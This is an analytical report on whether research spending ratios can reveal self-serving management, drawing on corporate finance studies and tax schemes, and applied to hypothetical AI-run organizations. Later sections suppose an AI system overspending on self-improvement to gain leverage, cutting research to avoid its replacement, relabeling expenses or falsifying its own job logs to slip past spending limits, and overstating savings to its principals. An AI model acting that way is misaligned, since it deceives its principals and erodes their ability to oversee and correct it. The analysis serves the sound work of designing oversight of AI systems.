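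Biotechnology companies and AI developers are also funded differently. Biotechnology investors often pay in stages, and a failed trial can end the funding for a drug. Each trial has a stated goal, and a regulator decides whether the results justify selling the product. AI developers also depend on investors, but they don't have to pass a comparable external test before moving from one model to the next. Benchmark scores rise with almost every model, and investors can't tell from them whether customers will pay. Unlike an experimental drug, an AI model can help design its successor, which bears directly on self-improvement.

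For companies with little revenue, R&D as a share of total operating costs is a steadier measure. It can't exceed 100%, and a sudden jump in sales affects it only through the cost of serving the new customers. The share was 82% at Moderna in 2019. At OpenAI it fell from 63% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, and at Zhipu it fell from 77% in the first half of 2025 to 68% in the first half of 2026. The developers' shares moved much less than their R&D intensity, which suggests that their priorities changed less than the ratios to revenue imply. But the shares also fell while research spending rose, because serving customers became a larger part of the business.

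### Self-improvement as a declared strategy

In its half-year report, Zhipu tells shareholders that AI is starting to take over three parts of its training system. One model produces training data while another checks it. Models help build the practice tasks, called environments, that later models learn from. An agent based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model helped engineers rewrite the software that runs GLM models for customers. Zhipu calls the end state "recursive self-improvement" and its technical vision "Fully Self Training."

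Zhipu says its engineers are still heavily involved, and it describes its working method as "AI performs the work, while people make the decisions." By that description, Zhipu isn't an AI-run organization. It also promises that people will continue to assess the models' capabilities and risks, and that it will invite outside institutions to evaluate them independently.

Some of this self-improvement benefited customers. According to Zhipu, the rewritten software tripled the performance of its service on Chinese-made chips, and the cost of producing each unit of text fell by 80% from the start of 2026. The company also argues that each sharp rise in its revenue followed an improvement in its models. This timing is only weak evidence for the claim, because demand for AI that writes code was rising across the industry. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the same period, and Zhipu would probably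 have gained some customers even with a less capable model.

Anthropic also discusses self-improvement in its prospectus for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies, concludes that the core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop," which he equates with recursive self-improvement. By his account, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The amended filing adds a risk factor, quoted by Rijo, warning that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Meeting that definition could bring additional safety rules into effect.

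These statements make it harder to infer drift from heavy self-improvement spending, because the managers announced the spending in advance and asked investors to pay for it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Buyers will have had the chance to read about the strategy before they invest.

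Shareholders' consent has limits, though. Anthropic's seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so new shareholders who thought research spending was too high could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. A separate trust can elect a majority of the directors. Shareholders may also accept a research budget that the wider public would reject. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

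The claim that a developer must improve its AI or lose to its rivals may well be true, but it can justify almost any level of spending, since each company's increase gives the others a reason to spend more. An AI-run developer could make the same claim sincerely or use it to hide a preference for its own growth, and its published strategy might read much like those human managers have already written.

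## Has high research spending been a sign of self-serving management?

Self-serving managers have sometimes spent too much on research and sometimes too little, so high R&D intensity has been a poor guide to a manager's motives. The American economist Michael Jensen made the best-known argument that they overspend.

### Spare cash and weak oversight

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues that managers have reasons to keep free cash flow that shareholders would be better off receiving. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital, the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. A larger company gives managers more resources to command, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates posts for the people they want to promote. Paying for projects from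 the company's own cash also lets them avoid asking investors for money and having their plans examined.

Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought in a great deal of cash just as customers began to use less oil. The industry needed to shrink, but it went on exploring, and some companies bought unrelated businesses. Exxon acquired an office equipment maker and Mobil a retailer. He cites estimates that each dollar spent on exploration and development yielded oil and gas worth at most about 90 cents, and perhaps less than 60.

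Many attempts at both oil exploration and research fail, but investors reacted to the two differently. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration. Jensen notes that share prices tended to rise when industrial companies announced more investment, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found much the same for increases in R&D. His theory concerns companies with plenty of cash and few good projects, and does not imply that research is usually wasteful.

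Today's most research-intensive companies do not fit that description. OpenAI's R&D spending exceeded its revenue in 2025, so it had no spare cash and depended on investors. Jensen expects less trouble at fast-growing companies like this one, because they must regularly raise money in the financial markets, where investors judge their projects. By his argument, an overseer should worry more about a profitable, slow-growing organization that spends 15% of its revenue on research than about a loss-making one that spends 147%. The argument is weaker for AI developers than for most companies, because investors find their projects hard to judge.

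### What 432 companies got for their money

Jensen (1993), in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, tried to measure the waste directly. He studied 432 companies with 1989 sales of at least $250 million and complete records from the end of 1979 to the end of 1990. For each company, he added R&D to net capital spending (capital spending minus depreciation). He calculated what the owners would have had if the company had put that money into investments of similar risk earning 10% a year, and compared that with the company's actual value in 1990. The calculation adjusts for dividends, borrowing and share sales.

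General Motors did worst. It spent $67.2 billion, of which $42.7 billion was R&D and $24.5 billion was net capital spending. If it had instead deposited each year's amount at the end of the year and earned 10%, it would have had about $109 billion by the end of 1990, when its shares were worth $26.2 billion. After the other adjustments, Jensen estimates the loss at $100.7 billion, more than GM spent, because it includes the return its owners gave up.

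The size of the loss also depends on what GM would have been worth if it had done no research and only replaced worn-out equipment. The $100.7 billion figure is based on its shares ending up worthless. If the shares had kept their 1979 value, the loss would be $115.2 billion. If they had kept that value but GM had been unable to pay its shareholders anything in the meantime, the loss would be $90.0 billion. The table gives Jensen's preferred measure, which is based on worthless shares, and the range across all three.

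| Company, 1980–1990 | R&D ($ billion) | Net capital spending ($ billion) | Gain or loss ($ billion) | Range ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 42.7 | 24.5 | −100.7 | −115.2 to −90.0 |
| IBM | 36.8 | 25.4 | −11.8 | −49.4 to −5.4 |
| Xerox | 7.1 | 2.7 | −8.4 | −13.6 to −8.0 |
| Kodak | 10.1 | 6.4 | −4.6 | −12.4 to −1.8 |
| AT&T | 19.3 | 24.7 | +2.1 | −34.5 to +21.3 |
| Intel | 2.5 | 1.8 | +3.2 | +1.8 to +3.2 |
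| Merck | 5.4 | 1.8 | +28.0 | +22.6 to +28.1 |
| General Electric | 11.9 | 8.0 | +29.9 | +18.4 to +36.4 |

By the preferred measure, the average company gained about $1.1 billion and the median company $200 million, but a quarter lost $109 million or more. Jensen blames boards of directors for letting the losses continue. GM's board did not remove its chief executive until 1992, after the company had reported $6.5 billion of losses over two years. He argues that directors often knew too little to act sooner because the chief executive almost always decided what information they received.

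An overseer using R&D intensity to look for self-serving management would have wrongly suspected Merck rather than GM. Going by the sales in their annual reports, Merck spent about 11% of its revenue on R&D in 1990 and GM just under 5%. Carmakers normally spend a smaller share than drug companies, so comparing GM with its own industry would have been fairer, but the other big American carmakers had the same problem. Ford had the second-largest loss of the 432 companies, at $25.4 billion, and Chrysler was also among the 35 worst.

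Jensen's figures have serious weaknesses as evidence about research. They combine spending on laboratories with spending on factories, so GM's loss would look the same if its research had succeeded and its factories had failed badly. They also depend on share prices at a single date, so IBM's loss does not include the $50 billion fall in the value of its shares over the next two years. Jensen acknowledges that he left out companies that failed and that the 1980s were unusually good for share prices, both of which make the average result look better than it should.

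GM also had problems that research spending did not cause. Its share of the US market fell from 62.6% in 1980 to 19.8% in 2009, and *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* attributes much of the collapse to a failure to understand and respond to its competitors. Managers who honestly underestimated Toyota could have caused the same loss as managers who wanted a bigger company. Jensen measured how badly the money was spent, but his figures can't show whether the managers were mistaken or self-serving.

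### Good returns after increases and after cuts

Shareholders have tended to do well after large, unexpected increases in research spending, which would be unlikely if managers usually raised research budgets for their own benefit. In *An Examination of Long-Term Abnormal Stock Returns and Operating Performance*, Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique (2004) studied 8,313 cases between 1951 and 2001 in which a company unexpectedly raised its R&D by a significant amount. Over the long term, the companies' shares had significantly positive abnormal returns, meaning they earned more than shares of that kind normally would. The companies' abnormal operating performance was also significantly positive. Eberhart and colleagues conclude that the increases were good investments and that the stock market was slow to recognize how good.

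The sample is far larger than Jensen's and covers only R&D, so it is stronger evidence on what a jump in research spending signals. On average, such jumps were a good sign. But an average over thousands of cases can still include some self-serving increases. Most of the companies were also small and growing, while Jensen's theory is about large companies that have run out of good projects.

Chan, Lin and Wang (2015), in *The information content of R&D reductions*, studied R&D cuts and also found good returns. An earlier version, *Market Valuation of Decreases in R&D Expenditures*, covers 3,594 large cuts between 1975 and 2005. Each company had been spending at least 5% of its assets on R&D and reduced that spending by an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets. The average cut was about 40% of the research budget. Over the next five years, the companies' shares earned about 0.89% a month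 more than expected, which compounds to roughly 70%.

The earlier version attributes these gains to the end of overinvestment. In the year before the cut, the median company's sales growth had slowed to 3.2% while its R&D was still growing by 12.6%. Companies with few opportunities for growth gained the most from cutting. If managers had been sacrificing the future to improve the current year's profits, performance should have risen and then fallen back, but it didn't. The published version considers the firm's life cycle as an explanation, which puts less blame on managers. A company may be right to spend heavily on research while it is young and to cut back when it matures, and it may do so a little late because research budgets are slow to adjust.

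Both unexpected rises and unexpected falls in research spending were therefore good news for shareholders on average. Abnormal returns measure only what investors failed to expect, so they don't show whether a typical company spends the right amount. Research-heavy companies may also earn high returns for reasons the usual adjustments miss, although Chan, Lin and Wang's result held after controlling for R&D intensity and earlier increases. In either case, an overseer who knew only that a company's R&D spending had changed sharply could not have inferred that its managers were serving themselves.

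### Cutting research to protect profits

Accounting rules give managers a reason to spend too little on research. US companies must generally deduct R&D spending from profit in the year they incur it, so cutting $5 million of research adds $5 million to that year's profit before tax. It may be years before anyone misses the products that the research would have produced.

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance executives what their companies would do if they were about to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 300 of the 401 companies surveyed answered this question, and almost 80% of those said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance. Some 55% would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value, while only 8% would change an accounting assumption. Technology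 companies were the most willing to take either of the first two steps, as 90% would cut discretionary spending and 72% would delay a project.

More than three-quarters of the executives said that managers want to hit targets partly to protect their reputations. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." But most thought they were making the right choice, because missing a target could make the share price fall sharply and hurt the owners too.

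Only 10.4% of the executives contacted for the survey replied. The question was also hypothetical and grouped R&D with advertising and maintenance, so some of the 80% might not have cut R&D. But executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to harm their companies, and Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher.

Company records support part of what the executives said. *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (Bushee, 1998) looked at companies that could turn an expected fall in earnings into a rise by cutting R&D. Ignoring tax, a company that earned $100 million last year and expects $97 million this year could do this by cutting a little over $3 million. These companies were less likely to cut R&D when institutions such as pension funds and investment companies owned more of their shares. They were significantly more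 likely to cut it when a very large part of their shares belonged to institutions that trade often and buy shares whose prices are rising.

These traders are a minority. *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors* (Bushee, 2004) classifies 31% of US institutional investors between 1983 and 2002 as "transient", with small stakes and high turnover. One typical transient investor sold almost three-quarters of its portfolio every quarter. The other 69% of institutions tended to hold their shares through a fall in earnings. McConnell and Wahal (1998) found in *Do Institution Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?* that institutional shareholders allowed managers to invest more in R&D than individual shareholders would.

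In *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*, Gentry and Shen (2012) studied US manufacturing companies from 1979 to 2005 and found that managers tended to reduce R&D intensity the year after missing analysts' forecasts. The tendency was weaker at companies that more analysts followed. Gentry and Shen attribute the cuts to self-interest, so the warning sign of self-serving management in their data is a fall in R&D intensity.

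Investors seem able to tell some self-serving R&D cuts from cuts that correct overspending. Tong and Zhang report in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* that share prices react badly when a company cuts R&D to meet a short-term earnings goal, but less badly if the company had been overinvesting in R&D.

Cutting research can also be an honest way to communicate with investors. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) argues that a healthy company whose share price has fallen for no good reason may cut investment to prove that it can still deliver profits. The paper tests this using a 2003 scandal over trading by mutual funds, which drove down the shares of some companies that had done nothing wrong. Those companies became more likely to meet or just beat their earnings targets by cutting R&D and other investment. Investors responded favorably and the share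 prices recovered faster, though the research was still lost.

### How an AI system's motives might differ

The managers in these studies wanted higher pay, more people under them, less scrutiny and a secure career. An AI system draws no salary, has no future employer to impress, and may not have motives in the sense that a manager does. Even so, if its training rewarded higher benchmark scores, it might keep funding the work that raises them. An overseer could not look for the usual human warning signs, such as a bonus that depends on sales.

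Time horizons also differ. A manager who expects to leave in three years may never see the benefits of a ten-year research program, which encourages cuts. An AI system does not retire, but its principals might replace it with a newer model within months, so its horizon could be much longer or much shorter than a manager's. The principals could also recreate the human problem by instructing the system to meet quarterly earnings targets. It might then cut research even without self-interest, just as the finance executives said they would.

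GM's research budget gave its managers a bigger company to run, but it did not make them better at handling their board. The most important difference with an AI system is that self-improvement spending could make it better at forecasting, persuading and finding ways around restrictions. Its principals might then hand it more decisions, including decisions about the next research budget. The chief executives Jensen described already controlled most of what their directors saw. An AI system in the same position could get better at using that control with every round of spending, so overspending might be harder to stop the longer it lasted.

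But an AI system that favored its own aims might want less research if it foresaw that the research could produce a replacement with different aims. Unusually low spending on self-improvement could then be a sign of self-serving management, as a falling research budget sometimes was at human-run companies.

One remedy Jensen recommended was debt, because a company that owes regular payments to lenders has less cash for its managers to waste, whatever their motives. The same would be true of an AI-run organization. Long contracts for computing power, like Anthropic's, also commit future cash, but they commit it to machines that an AI-run organization could use for self-improvement whenever sales fell short.

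## What happens when a research spending ratio becomes an official threshold?

Companies change what they report when money depends on it. In China, manufacturers that reported R&D above a set share of sales could pay tax on their profits at 15% instead of 25%, and many reported a share just over the threshold. At the large companies that took part, about a quarter of the reported R&D was probably other spending. Moving an expense into or out of the R&D category without changing the work is called relabeling.

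### The US research credit

The United States rewards companies for spending more on research than their own past would predict. Congress created the research credit in 1981, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015, according to the US Treasury. Under the regular method,

credit = 20% × (this year's research expenses − base amount),

where the base amount is a "fixed-base percentage" multiplied by the company's average sales over the previous four years. For an older company, the IRS defines that percentage as total research expenses from 1984 to 1988 divided by total sales in the same years, up to a maximum of 16%. Under the US Code (2018), the base amount can never be less than half of this year's research expenses.

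Suppose a company spent $40 million on research in 1984–88 on sales of $500 million, which gives it a fixed-base percentage of 8%. Its sales have recently averaged $1,000 million, so its base amount is $80 million. If it spends $100 million on research this year, it earns a credit of 20% of the $20 million difference, or $4 million. If its sales had averaged $1,250 million instead, the base amount would be $100 million and the same spending would earn no credit.

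The company could try to raise its credit to $6 million by relabeling $10 million of routine engineering as research. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations guards against this by requiring the same definition of research in the base years as in the current year. If routine engineering also took 1% of sales in the 1980s, the fixed-base percentage rises to 9%, the base amount rises to $90 million, and the credit falls back to $4 million. The rule works only if someone can still find out what the company did in the 1980s.

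New companies have no such history, so the US Code sets their fixed-base percentage at 3% for their first five years and later replaces it with a figure that reflects their actual spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* describes an alternative simplified credit that companies can choose instead, which ignores sales and compares this year's research spending with the average of the previous three years.

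Under the regular method, the credit for very research-intensive companies does not depend on their past research spending. The fixed-base percentage cannot exceed 16%, so once research expenses pass 32% of average past sales, the base amount is always half of this year's research expenses. The company then earns a credit of 10% of those expenses. OpenAI would be far above the 32% threshold if most of its R&D qualified.

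### China's lower tax rate for research-intensive companies

China's InnoCom program relies far more on a single measure, R&D intensity. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied how manufacturers responded to the program. Before 2008, a company with an R&D intensity of at least 5% could qualify for a 15% tax rate, when the standard rate for domestic companies was 33%. A 2008 reform cut the standard rate to 25% and replaced the single threshold with three that depend on a company's sales.

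A company also had to earn 60% of its sales from high-tech products, employ enough graduates and research staff, and pass a special audit. Chen and colleagues consider some of these requirements easy to influence, so the R&D ratio was the strictest test.

A hypothetical large manufacturer has sales of 1,000 million renminbi (RMB), taxable profit of RMB 100 million and R&D of RMB 29 million, or 2.9% of sales. At the standard rate it owes RMB 25 million in tax. If it spends RMB 1 million more on research, it reaches the 3% threshold and owes just under RMB 15 million. If it instead relabels RMB 1 million of travel expenses as research, it saves about the same amount of tax without doing any more research.

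Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, of which 8% reported any R&D, and a separate survey for 2006 and 2007. In 2011, large companies clustered only at an R&D intensity of 3%, medium-sized ones only at 4% and small ones only at 6%. In the 2006 and 2007 data, the only cluster was at 5%. Xu, one of the four economists, recalled in an interview republished by Impactful Research (2021) that two of his future co-authors showed him this kind of clustering in 2016. He gave the threshold for small companies as 5%, which is what China lowered it to in 2016.

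Foreign-owned companies already paid low tax rates before 2008, and the large ones did not cluster at any research spending ratio. After the reform took away their special rates, they clustered at 3%, as other companies did. That change is hard to explain by anything except the tax rule.

To measure the response, Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution far from each threshold and used it to estimate how many companies would have been at each ratio without the program. They then compared the estimate with the actual numbers.

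| Company size, by sales (2011) | Threshold | Average increase in reported R&D near the threshold | Companies that could have responded but didn't | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over RMB 200 million) | 3% | 25% | 50% | 0.8% of sales |
| Medium (RMB 50–200 million) | 4% | 17% | 57% | 1.3% of sales |
| Small (under RMB 50 million) | 6% | 10% | 80% | 1.4% of sales |

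### Separating relabeling from real research

The last column of the table is the main evidence of relabeling. Chinese accounting rules place R&D within administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment, but the tax records list R&D separately. The other administrative expenses dropped sharply at each group's own threshold, but not at the other groups' thresholds. Doing more research would not by itself explain a drop at exactly that point. For large companies, the drop was equal to about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

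This comparison alone can't establish how much companies relabeled, because those that chose to qualify may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some may really have cut administration to pay for research, or started to record research they had overlooked. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other main estimates hardly changed.

They found no sign that companies manipulated their sales. If companies had understated revenue to raise their ratios, average sales would have dipped at the R&D thresholds, but they did not. Companies also did not cluster just above the sales levels at which a lower R&D threshold applied. China's value-added tax leaves an invoice for each transaction with a business partner, which makes sales hard to falsify. Managers may also have wanted to avoid understating sales because sales counted toward their own performance reviews.

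Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each company weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research, the cost of certification, and the risk of punishment for relabeling. They chose the model's parameters so that 30,000 simulated companies reproduced the patterns in the data for large firms. In the fitted model:

- Relabeling made up 24.2% of the R&D that participating companies reported, on average. It ranged from 4.3% at the 10th percentile to 42.3% at the 90th.
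- The median participant also increased its real R&D by 16.4%.
- Doubling real R&D raised a company's productivity by 9%.
- A little relabeling was cheap, but the cost rose steeply. Once a quarter of a company's reported R&D was false, relabeling slightly more cost about five times as much as it had at the start.

The 24.2% is a share of all the R&D these companies reported, not of the increase. Combining it with the median rise in real R&D gives a rough estimate of relabeling's share of the increase. A company that would have spent 100 without the program would spend about 116 with it and report about 154, so relabeling would account for about two-thirds of the increase. In a draft revised in 2019, Chen and colleagues put that share at only 30%. The rough calculation mixes a median with an average, and the draft used an earlier version of the model, so relabeling's share of the increase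 is much less certain than its share of the total.

Research on a British tax subsidy suggests that companies can respond to an incentive with a large increase in real R&D. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies on either side of a size limit for a more generous subsidy. Those that qualified spent more on R&D and patented more. Relabeling other spending as R&D would not have produced the additional patents. However, the limit applied to a company's assets, so companies had no R&D target to hit.

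The size of the reward and the quality of the audits also affect how much companies relabel. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a 6% threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share of R&D by almost 10 percentage points. They also simulated replacing the Chinese program with a US-style credit, which was a much cheaper way for the government to raise real research if companies relabeled nothing. The two cost the same when companies relabeled about 14% of the R&D they reported, and the credit cost more when they relabeled 24%. A credit is open to every company, so auditors have more companies to cover, while a threshold lets them concentrate on the companies that apply.

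### The European Union's two ratios

EU rules limit government subsidies to companies but allow larger ones for an "innovative enterprise". For example, a small innovative enterprise can receive up to twice the usual maximum for some kinds of start-up aid. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), a company can qualify if R&D made up at least 10% of its operating costs in one of the previous three years, as certified by an external auditor. The European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* is due to produce a revised regulation, planned to take effect on January 1, 2027.

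The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/720* (2026) recommends a broader definition to governments but does not require them to use it. A company qualifies if its R&D spending reached 10% of operating costs or 5% of net sales in at least one of the last three financial years. A company with €100 million in sales and €90 million in operating costs would need €9 million of R&D spending to pass the cost test but only €5 million to pass the sales test.

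One year of high R&D spending is enough to qualify, so timing matters. If this company spends €4 million on R&D every year, it fails both tests. If it spends €3.5 million in each of two years and €5 million in the third, it passes with the same €12 million total. A company can also qualify without meeting either ratio if it is developing something new to its industry that carries a risk of technological or industrial failure. This gives an innovative company with a low ratio less reason to relabel other spending as R&D.

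### A ceiling on defense contractors' research

An AI-run organization under a limit on self-improvement spending would gain by reporting too little R&D, the opposite of the Chinese manufacturers' incentive. The closest historical case is a set of ceilings that the US Defense Department negotiated with its contractors from the 1970s to the early 1990s, though these were dollar amounts rather than ratios.

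In 1970 Congress passed a law requiring ceilings on what the department paid, through overhead, for contractors to prepare bids and do research they chose themselves. *Government Contracting* (1992), a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, describes the procedure. Government specialists visited a contractor and reviewed its research program, the two sides negotiated a ceiling, and the contractor could then include costs up to that amount in its overhead. Contractors prepared elaborate brochures for the reviews, and some descriptions of a single project ran to more than 30 pages.

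Suppose a contractor had a ceiling of $50 million and spent $60 million on its own research. If 80% of its business was with the Defense Department, it would lose $8 million in reimbursement on the last $10 million. If it recorded that $10 million as production engineering, which had no such ceiling, it could recover the $8 million.

In a December 1992 letter to Congress, GAO (1992) reported that some contractors had improperly classified research and bidding costs as manufacturing and production engineering. GAO expected higher limits to reduce the problem. The letter is direct evidence that a ceiling can lead companies to hide research, but it does not estimate how many contractors were involved or how much money they had moved.

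Congress dropped the ceilings because the defense budget was shrinking and it wanted contractors to do more of their own research. It also hoped to save the cost of reviews and negotiations. For three years from late 1992, large contractors' allowable costs could grow by 5% a year after inflation. After that, contractors could include all reasonable costs that properly belonged to their government work.

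Predictions of what this would do differed. An industry association expected it to cost the government about $100 million, while the Defense Department expected about $1 billion a year by 1996. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that more government support would lead to more research. Defense officials expected little change in the amount of research, and industry representatives thought it might fall. GAO also objected to the department's audit agency planning to stop publishing annual figures on these costs, because nobody could check the predictions without them. The department agreed to resume publishing the figures.

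Companies sometimes leave research out of their accounts even when no limit applies. In *Missing R&D*, Koh and Reeb (2015) found that 10.5% of US companies that reported no R&D figure had received patents, 14 times the share among companies that reported R&D of zero. Carelessness, secrecy or a different reading of the rules could explain these omissions, so they do not show how far a company would go to stay under a limit.

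### Other ways to move the ratio

A company can also change its ratio without mislabeling any expenses. The table starts with a hypothetical AI-run organization that has $1,000 million in revenue, spends $100 million on R&D, and wants to report a lower ratio.

| Step | R&D / revenue ($ million) | Reported ratio | Where an auditor could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0% | |
| Relabel $30 million of AI training as customer service | 70 / 1,000 | 7.0% | Logs of computing jobs |
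| Capitalize $30 million of software development and spread it over five years | 76 / 1,000 | 7.6% | Cash spending and new assets |
| Replace $30 million of its own research with a license for finished technology | 70 / 1,000 | 7.0% | Contracts with suppliers |
| Acquire a distributor with $400 million of sales and no R&D | 100 / 1,400 | 7.1% | Separate accounts for each business |
| Sell $400 million of services to an affiliate and buy similar services back | 100 / 1,400 | 7.1% | Consolidated accounts |

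Several of these steps can be legitimate. Accounting rules require companies to capitalize some software costs, which means recording them as an asset and charging them to later years. A company may buy a distributor because it needs one. It may also buy a laboratory whose past research then appears in the accounts mainly as part of the purchase price. Reporting cloud sales gross instead of net would also lower the ratio.

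Official definitions close some of these routes. The EU recommendation counts research contracts and licensed patents as R&D if the company buys them on market terms. In the US credit, research that a company buys from others generally counts at 65% of its cost, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. An organization that moved $10 million of work from its own laboratory to a contractor would lower its measured research by $3.5 million. The EU recommendation also combines a company with the companies it controls, using consolidated accounts where they exist. Consolidation cancels sales within the group, so the affiliate in the table would no longer help unless the AI systems controlled it informally, without owning it.

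### Finding false classifications

China's invoice records made it hard for companies to invent expenses, because each purchase also appeared in a supplier's books. The records were much less useful against relabeling other expenses as research. A travel invoice proves that a company paid for a trip, but not whether the trip was for research or sales. Chen and colleagues note that an audit of a single company might not catch this, and they could see the pattern only by comparing thousands of companies.

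An overseer of one AI-run organization would not have thousands of others to compare it with. A ratio that stayed just below a ceiling for years would deserve attention, since changes in revenue alone usually move it, but an organization that honestly obeyed the ceiling would show the same pattern. The overseer could also use the other part of the Chinese method, which is to examine neighboring expenses. If R&D spending stopped rising at the ceiling just as "customer service computing" began to rise faster than the number of customers, relabeling would be a plausible explanation. The overseer could then add the two categories together, since relabeling between them would not change the total.

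Research spending is also easier to check when it has its own line in the accounts. Redstone GCI's *DFARS Case 2017-D018*, a consultancy's summary of later US defense rules, describes a requirement for contractors to report their own research separately from other overhead. Separate reporting helps against relabeling only if auditors also test the neighboring cost categories.

For an AI-run organization, much of the outside evidence would come from suppliers of computing power. Their invoices can show how much computing power the organization bought, but not whether it was used to serve customers or to train the organization's own successor. To determine that, an auditor would need job logs, which the AI systems under examination might write themselves. Logs kept by the supplier or collected by the overseer's own software would be harder to falsify.

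The auditor could also work backward from results, as Koh and Reeb did with patents. If an organization deployed a markedly more capable AI system but had recorded too little research spending to have developed it, it had either bought the system or left some research spending out of its accounts. Supplier contracts would help the auditor tell which.

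## Which benchmark, if any, fits an AI-run organization?

No single benchmark fits. An industry's R&D intensity is a reasonable guide to what an AI-run organization should spend on the products it sells, but human-run firms have no close equivalent of spending on the AI that runs the organization. For this self-improvement spending, the most useful reference is a budget that the principals set after looking at the organization's own history and the price of similar AI. These conclusions are inferences from human-run organizations.

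### Five possible benchmarks

The obvious benchmark is the industry whose products the organization sells. An AI-run drug company has the same customers and regulators as its human-run rivals, and its owners could have invested in those rivals instead, so the drug industry's 17.8% in the US survey is a natural starting point. But that figure reflects what research costs when people do most of it. If AI made research much cheaper, the right share could be higher or lower. The figure also includes almost nothing comparable to an AI-run organization's work on improving itself.

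Another option is to use a research-heavy industry as the benchmark, whatever the organization sells. An AI-run trucking company uses software where its rivals employ dispatchers and managers, so it might have more in common with a software publisher than with other truckers. However, software publishers sell what their research produces, while a trucking company sells deliveries. The choice of industry is also arbitrary. Average R&D intensity is nearly twice as high for chip companies as for software publishers, and an AI system defending its budget could pick the higher figure.

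Today's AI developers are the only large organizations that spend most of their research money on making AI more capable. But OpenAI could spend 147% of its revenue on R&D in 2025 only because investors covered the difference. An organization funded only by its own revenue could not do this for long. Developers may also become a less independent benchmark. AI already leads part of the research at Anthropic, and if AI systems also came to control developers' budgets, any bias they had toward self-improvement would raise the benchmark.

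Comparing an organization with its own past avoids the lasting differences between firms, which account for most of the variation in R&D intensity. This works best for a company that people ran for years before AI took over, because the AI's preferences cannot have affected the older accounts. But the handover also changes costs. If the company replaces $50 million of office salaries with $20 million of computing power and spends $10 million improving its AI, its self-improvement spending rises from nothing to $10 million, yet the owners may be delighted because they save $20 million overall. A company that AI has run from the start has no record from before AI control, and any slow drift in its spending becomes part of its baseline.

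The principals could instead ignore outside comparisons and choose a level themselves. This is the only benchmark that starts from what they want, which is the standard drift should be measured against. Owners are entitled to spend 3% of revenue on self-improvement even if every competitor spends 10%. But they need some basis for the number. If they rely on the AI system's advice, it can influence the limit on its own growth. They could guess, but if the guess is too low, they may lose customers to a rival with better AI.

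### Why better AI differs from a new drug

When an AI-run drug company improves its AI, the improvement can help with purchasing, pricing, trial planning and the research that leads to the next improvement. A successful drug, by contrast, gives a company a new product to sell but doesn't make its managers better at choosing projects or its chemists better at chemistry.

Suppose an AI-run company spends $600 million a year on operations and $150 million on research. For $20 million it can develop a better AI system that does every task at 4% lower cost. That saves $24 million a year on operations and $6 million on research, so the investment pays for itself in eight months. A $20 million laboratory tool that cut only research costs by 4% would take more than three years to pay for itself. The company could therefore have good reason to spend far more on improving its own AI than a human-run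 drug company spends on laboratory tools.

AI developers already get some of this benefit. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, after allowing for the extra computing power that more productive researchers justify. Even under the lower estimate, the effect could be large, and a drug has no such effect on the company that invents it.

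The difference is partly one of degree, because a company that has learned to make one messenger RNA vaccine can reuse much of the method for the next. But it cannot use that method to set its budget or negotiate with its suppliers.

A benchmark based on product research could therefore be too low for an AI-run organization that serves its principals well. But benefits spread over thousands of tasks are harder to verify than sales of a new drug. An AI system that overstated the 4% saving would be hard to catch, especially if it also prepared the cost estimates.

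### Product and process research

Product R&D creates or improves what a firm sells, while process R&D improves how the firm makes or delivers it. A new painkiller comes from product R&D, and a cheaper way to manufacture an existing one comes from process R&D. Self-improvement at an AI-run logistics company would mostly resemble process R&D, because the customer still buys a delivery.

*Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) explains why firms divide their research differently between products and processes. Process innovations are harder to sell on their own than product innovations and lead to less growth, so their value depends more on how much the firm already produces. A process that saves $2 a unit is worth $2 million a year to a firm making one million units a year and $20 million to a firm making ten million. A new product can attract new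 buyers or be licensed, so its value depends less on current output. This implies that within an industry, larger firms should devote a greater share of their research to processes.

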